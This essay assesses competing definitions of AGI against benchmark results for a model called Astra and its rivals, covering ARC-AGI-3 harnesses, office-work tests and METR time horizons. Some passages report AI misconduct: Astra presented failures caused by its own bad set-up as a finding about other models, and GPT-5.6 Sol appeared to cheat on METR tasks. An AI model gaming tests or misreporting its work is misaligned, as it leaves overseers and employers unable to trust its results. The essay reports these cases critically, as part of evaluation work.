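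OpenAI's results table for Astra has no hearing tests, so it does not show whether the model can now judge a rhythm or tell which of two notes is higher. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a set of computer tasks, compared with 75 for its predecessor, but Hendrycks and colleagues require a comparison with an average well-educated adult.

In 2025, models from different companies already differed widely in how often they invented facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, the test Hendrycks and colleagues use with a limit of 5%. A model can stay under that limit without knowing more, by declining to answer when it is unsure. Khoja and Hiscott report that Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often than OpenAI's, at a rate approaching that of people. GPT-5's result is therefore unlikely to be due to a general limit of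 language models.

The evidence on Astra is thin. OpenAI's results table has no SimpleQA score. It lists a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for Astra's predecessor, but this seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, not invented facts about the world.

Astra's network alone still has a gap in long-term storage. Astra scores 96.3% at finding particular items in a text of between half a million and a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but that tests working memory. People disagree about whether Astra's notes and searches in Codex count as remembering.

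### Why they exclude workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the use of a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Their main example is a very long context window, which lets a model have a large amount of text in view at once. A developer can paste in an entire codebase and the history of a project, and the model will seem to remember both. In their view, this is expensive, strains the model's attention, and fails on work that accumulates over days or weeks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises other parts of their definition but agrees on this point, writing that models use long contexts or outside retrieval "to fake persistence".

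The other example Hendrycks and colleagues give is search. A model that looks up a fact before answering will invent fewer facts, but they argue that the search hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably find what is already in its network, and it has no growing store of its own experiences. They therefore require graders to turn off outside tools when testing storage and invented facts, and to start a new session before testing storage so that the model can no longer see the original material.

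Psychologists do not let people bring a notebook to a memory test, because the result would then depend more on the notebook than on memory. Models should be tested without outside tools for the same reason. Such tests also help predict some failures in use. A model that succeeds because a harness fetched the right document may fail when the harness fetches the wrong one or the user moves to a product without search.

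But a machine is harder to separate from its tools than a person is from a notebook, because an AI system has no natural boundary like the head. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could also count as using a strength in writing to overcome a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless tested GPT-5 in a mode that could use such reasoning. They allow search for questions about current affairs, since a fixed network can't be expected to know who is president without it. They also give points for generating images, though they acknowledge that people often need tools to draw anything complicated. They would accept a memory module that continually adjusts the network's weights, but not a file of notes that serves the same purpose.

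The cost of a workaround is not a convincing criterion, because costs change. ARC Prize explains that Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from harnesses with different kinds of memory. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, and Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. The other harness preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed longer conversations, and Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000. The notes evidently lost something important, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. But the better result also came from supporting software, without changing the network's weights, and it cost less.

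Neither harness had to preserve anything for weeks, so the experiment does not show that software can replace long-term memory. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues designed could help to settle whether it can if graders also ran them with the notes switched on. Notes should be enough for recalling a phone number or a user's preference for the Oxford comma. They might be much less useful for recognising a stranger's voice two days later, because a voice is hard to describe in words, or for applying a correction when nothing in the new task prompts a search for it. If a system passed all of these tests, its user would have little reason to care where the memories were stored, although the result would still be the system's and not the model's.

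### Human categories and machine abilities

Factor analysis divides abilities according to how people differ. Krakauer tested whether AI systems differ in the same ways by treating models as the test-takers. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had results on all five of his core tests, and among these a single general component explained 90% of the variation, far more than the general factor, g, does in people.

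Much of this comes from progress over time, since early models did badly on all the tests and later ones did well on all of them. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%. The remaining pattern did not match the human categories very well. Scores on primary-school arithmetic problems correlated most strongly with scores on short programming tasks (0.90), and scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions (0.86). Hendrycks and colleagues use both kinds of mathematics problem to measure a single ability, mathematics. In these models, the more natural division may be between carrying out routine steps and solving very hard problems.

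Krakauer warns that his samples are too small for firm conclusions. He also found that many of the tests correlated negatively once he had subtracted the general component, and took this as a sign of specialisation. Some of this negative correlation is an artefact of the subtraction. When five tests depend about equally on the general component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to around −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. The clusters are more informative than the negative average, but they too may reflect how companies built the models, because developers train on overlapping data and aim at known benchmarks.

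Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that on-the-spot reasoning predicts people's scores on other tests but may not do so for AI, and they weight the ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine. They can therefore treat the theory as an inventory of what educated adults can do, without assuming that a model has the same internal organisation. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it means that a century of research on people lends less support to the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the theory with having been developed independently of any verdict about AI, but treats the adapted tests and their weights as choices that Hendrycks and colleagues must disclose and defend.

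Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every adult has to the same degree, because scores on it do not vary. These may be exactly the abilities a machine lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by asking, for example, what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. But they do not test whether a system can act on its own initiative, and according to the audit, they never specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Someone who thinks, as Will Conner suggested at Daily Nous, that AGI must choose its own goals could therefore deny that a system with a perfect score is AGI.

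### Who would score 100%?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% "signifies AGI", but few people would reach it. Only one person in ten reaches the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, and the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in the top fifth of those who took it. The speed tests need only average performance, but there are ten of them, and most adults are probably below average on at least one. The pass marks mix several levels of ability, and together they require more than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Chen and colleagues' objection applies here, because failing a standard that excludes most educated adults cannot prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

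Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, not just someone with a degree. One can therefore treat a perfect score as sufficient for AGI but not necessary. Khoja and Hiscott use a lower threshold of 95% in their forecast. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

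A lower threshold still gives strange results. Someone deaf from birth would lose all ten points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory, and could not score above 88. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system scoring 90% with nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Deafness shows that a part can be missing without limiting the rest very much, which weakens their comparison of intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. We cannot tell which missing abilities matter from the rule for adding up the ten scores by itself.

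Memory storage is the best candidate for an ability whose absence disqualifies a system. A deaf person can learn to sign, read and do almost any job, because the ability to learn makes up for the missing sense. A system that retains nothing, even through its harness, has no comparable way to fill its other gaps. David Duffy's comparison with people who have severe amnesia shows that such a system could still be intelligent. But those people usually kept the languages, skills and common sense they had gained from decades of ordinary learning, while the system depends on its developers having already trained it on whatever it will need.

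## The case that efficient learning is the test

If the ability to learn can make up for most other gaps, a test of AGI could measure learning directly instead of checking a list of abilities. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can give it any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

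Chess shows why Chollet treats people and machines differently. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same capacity to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such capacity, because its programmers did the learning and put what they learned into the program. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range of other tasks.

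He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalize from the practice to the test. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet presented this as a definition that researchers could measure and use, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right. A historian who is slow to learn new software may still be highly intelligent.

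Chollet later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AGI is a system that can learn whatever people can learn as efficiently as they do. By this definition, Astra's near-perfect score in research mathematics doesn't show that it is AGI, since OpenAI may have used extensive training to produce that skill. Its failures at office workflows don't show that it falls short of AGI either, provided it could learn those workflows as quickly as a new employee.

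### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, the first version of his test, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is different every time, so memorised answers should be useless. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and a sense of small numbers, which people seem to have from birth or soon after.

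According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% on the first ARC-AGI test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules, followed in March 2025. o3 scored 3% on it that April, compared with an average of 60% for ordinary people, according to a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

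By December 2025 the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 40 to 50%. Chollet attributed much of the rise to "preemptive brute forcing", in remarks to Fast Company that funkervogt (2026) quotes in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He believed OpenAI had spent tens of millions generating practice puzzles from the public samples and training its models on them. The technical paper reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers ARC's files use for those colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, though this doesn't prove that it could solve only puzzles like those it had seen.

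### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games. Its designers published 25 of them, which are easier than the rest, and kept 110 private so that developers could not train on them. A player sees a square of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few unlabelled controls. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player can take as long as it likes over each move because nothing changes until it acts.

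A game labelled cd82 shows what this requires. The display includes a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. A player can discover by trying the controls that one rotates the container and another dips it in paint. Nothing indicates that the pattern is a target. The player has to work out that the goal is to reproduce it, and that the container's orientation at each dip determines which side takes the new colour. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished all six levels.

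ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the best models of spring 2026 failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 kept assuming it was playing a game about falling sand or flooding an area with colour. Both models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the familiar game's rules.

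ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of moves by the number the player needs to finish, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and a model takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25% of the credit. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned earlier. In a five-level game, the last level is worth five times as much as the first, and a model that finishes only the first three levels cannot score above 40%.

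To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. Chollet said in a comment at the launch that many were unemployed or under-employed, whereas other benchmarks often use people with doctorates. The baseline for each level was at first the number of moves the second-best player made. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median number of moves among players who completed the level, to reduce the effect of a single lucky run.

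ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and the leading AI models 0.26%. The human score means that each game was finished by at least two testers, not that a typical tester finished them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) were successful. Only two of twelve people finished the game sp80. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The gap between the models and one ordinary person was therefore smaller than the announcement implied.

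### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark on 25 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%. In April the foundation released its human data and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Scores rose rapidly from July onwards, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
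|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Chollet had expected a leading model to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. A commenter in intenex's discussion of Astra's launch quotes him as saying that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. By November, models from three companies had scored above 97%, so Astra's result was not unique to that model or its developer.

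### Astra's two scores

Astra's figure in this list comes from the more favourable of the two harnesses ARC Prize tested it in. In the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, Astra's best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize uses this minimal harness to compare every company's models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it.

The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. Astra's best score with it was 99.9%. The adapter relies on general features that OpenAI offers to any developer, and ARC Prize uses it to measure how well a model performs with the memory its maker designed for it. In the adapter run with maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

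OpenAI had already explained in July why the harness made such a difference. After each move, the standard harness discarded the private reasoning behind it, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

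Astra's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from keeping a usable record rather than from more thinking. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize had a good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Before the launch, it tried one that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had put their own understanding of some games into the software. But the adapter contains no strategies for the games, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The 99.9% result is more relevant to whether a system can learn these games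 as efficiently as people do, but it is a result for the whole system, not the model alone.

OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its launch material set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, and admits that The Next Web's launch coverage repeated the mismatch. The commenter intenex noticed that OpenAI's own scorecard included an estimate of about 30% for Sol with preserved reasoning, and argued that Anthropic's Opus 5 would also have done much better with equivalent support. The Next Web reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Astra's lead over Sol is large in either harness, but OpenAI's presentation exaggerated it.

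Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that a draft of the launch page listed Astra's score as 98.6%, while the live page listed 99.99%. OpenAI had probably switched to the better run, since ARC Prize's own adapter runs produced 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% two settings lower. The difference hardly matters for a score so close to the maximum.

### Training data, cost and creativity

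Counting moves measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. His definition also accounts for what a system already knows, and Astra learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game. He wrote in 2019 that researchers should not use a test of this kind on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude Astra and every other large language model from the comparison.

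The games' designers tried to make such knowledge useless, and the failures in spring show that it could even hinder a model. But Astra benefited from some of what it had learned. It kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps had to follow in order. A person without training in mathematics or programming would be unlikely to take notes like these. Astra needed little experience of each game, but it had already had far more training than any person gets.

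Training on similar games would be a more serious problem. Long before any model passed, Chollet said on the Metacast podcast *LLMs won't lead to AGI* that if a model scored highly, people would need to look at how its developer had achieved the score. He said a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation. He expected companies to target ARC-AGI-3 as they had ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize made this harder by using different mechanics in the private games, but a developer could still generate thousands of unfamiliar games of its own. If OpenAI did that, Astra's score would show that it is good at learning small puzzle games, which is weaker evidence that it could learn a different kind of skill.

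Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 in computing for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The technical paper acknowledges that efficiency could also mean using less time or computation, and describes the choice to count only moves as "opinionated". Counting only moves is sensible in a test of learning, since prices fall and a system can learn even if it is slow or expensive. But it means that Astra matched people in how much experience it needed, not in the resources it used to learn from that experience.

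Ben Goertzel complains that Astra lacks a creative spark, but ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure creativity. Each game has a fixed goal chosen by its designer, and a player succeeds by discovering it. ARC Prize lists "open-ended innovation" among the things it wants future benchmarks to test. Creativity includes everyday acts as well as scientific breakthroughs. Almost anyone can make up a game for a bored child, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores provide no evidence about whether Astra can.

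### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

ARC Prize called Astra's result a milestone but did not call Astra AGI. It pointed out that the games are small and predictable, have definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Gary Marcus agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calling the success impressive but not proof of AGI. He said the key question was how robust Astra's ability to model new situations would be.

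Some readers saw this as a familiar retreat. The day after the benchmark's launch in March, funkervogt had predicted that models would score highly, enthusiasts would take it as proof that AGI was imminent, and Chollet would release ARC-AGI-4, saying that companies had gamed the test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the general pattern, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it, as happened with chess after Deep Blue.

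Chollet answered this charge in 2019. He argued that critics were right to dismiss chess programs, because playing chess is evidence of intelligence only in people, who have to learn the game. That answer is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, which he helped design as a test of learning itself. He can still say that 135 puzzle games are not the "broad range of tasks" his argument required, but then nobody should have treated the games as a measure of general intelligence when models were failing them.

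The record from before Astra's release mostly supports the foundation. In its technical paper, the foundation called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" and said that new versions would be necessary. It defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen, and did not equate this with AGI. On launch day, when every leading model scored below 1%, Knoop was already planning annual releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Chollet had been similarly cautious about an earlier success. In January 2025, Willison quoted him as saying that passing reveals "rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence.

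ARC Prize even relaxed one of its rules. The technical paper said the official leaderboard would not use a harness, but after testing Astra, the foundation decided to report adapter scores alongside the standard ones.

Its publicity was less careful. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a page written before the launch, called the benchmark the first to measure "human-like intelligence" and said that we could declare AGI once an artificial system learned as efficiently as humans. In April the foundation wrote that AGI "is here when a system can learn like a human", and presented its data as evidence that AGI had not yet arrived. A reader could reasonably have concluded that any system matching people on ARC-AGI-3 would be AGI.

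The two positions are compatible. If an AGI must be able to learn simple games as well as people do, failure rules a system out, but success removes only one reason for doubt. ARC Prize therefore reasonably declined to call Astra AGI on the strength of one benchmark, but it made too much of the earlier failures. The standard harness partly caused the low scores, and a score of 0.4% did not mean that a model was 0.4% of the way to human learning.

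The table of scores gives another reason for caution. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though both are meant to test the ability to learn something new. Success on ARC-AGI-3 might likewise not carry over to skills that take people months to learn, such as a language or a trade. Most people finish the ARC-AGI-3 games in less than 20 minutes, and Astra's network retains nothing from them afterwards.

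The objection about goalposts is stronger against another definition that ARC Prize uses. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, a representative of the foundation says that AGI will have arrived once nobody can find a problem that people can solve but AI can't. This standard stays fixed, because the set of things people can do stays roughly the same and each benchmark tests a different part of it. But the designers pick tasks that current models fail, so models will score low on a new benchmark at first even if they have already mastered almost everything else. The definition also doesn't specify how hard or how long people would have to look for such problems before concluding that none were left.

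## The case that doing most paid work is the test

ARC Prize's broadest standard is that nobody can find a problem people can solve but AI can't, so failing a trivial puzzle counts as much as failing at a profession. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, Astra's scores on puzzles and exams matter only if they help predict which jobs it could take over.

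### What the charter leaves open

"Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages. Counting occupations gives a rare trade as much weight as a common one, and counting wages gives an hour of surgery more weight than an hour of cleaning. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet about AI, but the charter has no fixed list, so anyone who wants to test a system against it has to choose a sample of work.

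Benchmark designers disagree about how to choose which work to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that select their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, such as chip design and quantitative trading. It leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but it can't show that AI does most of the valuable work, because the omitted fields include valuable work too.

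The charter doesn't specify a date for measuring paid work either. Most people once worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work, but nobody considers those machines a step towards AGI. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and the work people still do makes up more of the economy. If "most" refers to the work people are paid for at the time of judging, the standard gets harder to meet as AI improves.

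"Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. An employer might well choose an AI that does a job slightly worse than a person for a hundredth of the cost. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, takes the charter to mean that employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. That is stronger than "most", which requires only more than half. Todd also thinks the AI should be compared with people who specialise in the job, since employers don't hire at random. That standard is harder to meet than the one Chen and colleagues use, which compares the AI with one ordinary person. But the charter says "systems", in the plural, so a law model and a separate accounting model might meet it together, though neither would be general.

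"Highly autonomous" leaves open how much help a system may have. *The OpenAI Mission*, an early post by OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead, which sounds less demanding. An assistant that doubles a lawyer's output is valuable, but the lawyer is still doing the job. Human employees also get help, since managers set their goals and colleagues check their work. A fair reading would allow an AI as much instruction and checking as a competent person in the same job gets.

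### Why judge a system by whole jobs

A job combines skills that exams test separately. A bookkeeper has to find the invoices, notice that one is a duplicate, ask the supplier about it and remember the answer next month. If she does nine in ten of these tasks brilliantly but unpredictably gets one wrong, her employer can't use the accounts. Judging whole jobs therefore tests reliability, the ability to carry on work for days, and whether a worker notices and fixes her own mistakes, all of which are hard to judge from scores on isolated questions.

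The standard also determines how much each ability should count, which was a problem for the list of ten mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten equally, but in a job an ability matters only as much as the work requires it. A deaf person would lose points on their scale but could still work in most occupations, while someone unable to retain anything could work in almost none. The standard also allows workarounds, because an employer doesn't care whether a system stores a client's preferences in its network or in a file of notes, provided it uses them when they matter.

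Todd adds a reason to care about this particular threshold. An AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive. An AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like an increase in the number of workers, and he thinks it could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control of their future.

### Todd's argument that the standard was not met

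Todd was writing in early 2026, before Astra's release, in reply to people on X who said that GPT-5.3 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were already AGI. He judged the charter standard "clearly not reached". He accepted that the models were experts at programming tasks lasting several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. But he thought they were worse than almost everyone at managing anything longer than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, couldn't run a vending machine while someone was trying to cheat them, couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week, and were poor at judging how confident to be. They also couldn't finish a Pokémon game, although children can and the task is much more clearly defined than most office jobs.

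Some of his examples are already out of date. He listed novel research as a weakness compared with human experts, and Astra has since helped to prove a new theorem about prime numbers. But his general argument doesn't depend on every example. If a job needs several of these abilities, a model that lacks them can't do the job, even if it is excellent at other things.

A common response was that the models were already intelligent enough and lacked only the right scaffolding, also called a harness. Todd replied that some of the gaps seemed to him to be in the model's own skills. Even if they weren't, he argued, building the scaffolding is a large part of the challenge, so "if it's not been built yet, then we don't yet have AGI".

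Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against his first answer, because they show that a model can seem to lack a skill when it only lacks a record. His second answer is stronger, because a company can only employ a system that exists. But it also implies, though he doesn't discuss this, that a model that lacked only scaffolding could become AGI through a software update, with no change to the network and perhaps very little warning.

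### Astra at the office

OpenAI's launch results include three tests that resemble office work. None of them comes with a human score.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks from many occupations) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench (workflows across professions) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

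The OSWorld figure looks the best but is the least like employment. OpenAI used an offline version and reported a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work. A model that got 70% of the way through every task would score 70% without finishing any of them. Kan and colleagues criticize Agents' Last Exam, among other tests, for sampling work by GDP share or from the occupational catalogue, but this makes the test more relevant to the charter, which is about the economy as a whole.

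Without a human baseline, we can't tell from these scores whether Astra outperforms anyone. Epoch AI tried to solve this problem by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee, so 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest average, 65%.

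They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A person might also set the budget too low, but Astra's failure to identify its own set-up as a possible cause is more serious, because a manager who received the report would have to repeat much of the work to find the error.

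Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised every output if a colleague had submitted it. But the researchers had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI therefore looks worse on the remaining tasks than it would on the office's work as a whole. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the employee standard.

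Running a business is a still better test in one respect, because customers judge the results. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, had early access to Fable 5.2 in the autumn and asked it to start a profitable business. He also had it hack some hardware and carry out original academic research. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concluded that the model is "almost" AGI and that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. However, a trial before a product launch can't last very long, and Todd's doubts were about the later stages of running a business, when suppliers let the owner down and customers try to cheat.

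### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not the time the AI spends working.

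The two horizons can be far apart. A forum user, tdo (2025), quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who heard only the longer figure might give GPT-5 two-hour programming tasks, when they could expect it to succeed four times in five only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

The size of the gap depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's curve can be written as

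odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task and k is the steepness. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. For GPT-5 the two horizons imply that k is about 0.8, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. That is a gentle slope, and on a gentle slope the tasks have to be much shorter before the odds reach 4 to 1. By the same formula, 95% reliability would require tasks of about four minutes.

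The slope is gentle because a task's length is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could safely delegate those, even though the average success rate was around a half. Checking the output and running the model again would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks it always fails. Someone whose job includes all three kinds would still need to do those failed tasks herself or hire someone who could.

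Errors also accumulate. If a week's work consists of five tasks that must all be right, and success on each is independent, a worker who gets each task right 50% of the time completes the week without a mistake 3% of the time. At 80% the figure is 33%, which is still too low for a payroll department.

An 80% standard could still be too strict in some cases, because people fail at long tasks too. METR measured how often its professionals succeeded, but the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR usually reports models at fixed levels of reliability and does not compare them with that human rate. The objection is good if the question is whether AI outperforms people. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which is much smaller than the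 gap between GPT-5's two horizons.

The latest models are harder to measure. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, and METR's page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours by May. METR (2026) found a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model appeared to cheat. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure is the relevant one for the charter, because employers don't want to pay for work that only appears to be finished.

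*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon and the ratio between Astra's horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. This is a rough estimate, but METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If both keep doubling at the current pace, the 80% horizon will reach a working week in about nine months, when the 50% horizon will be more than five weeks.

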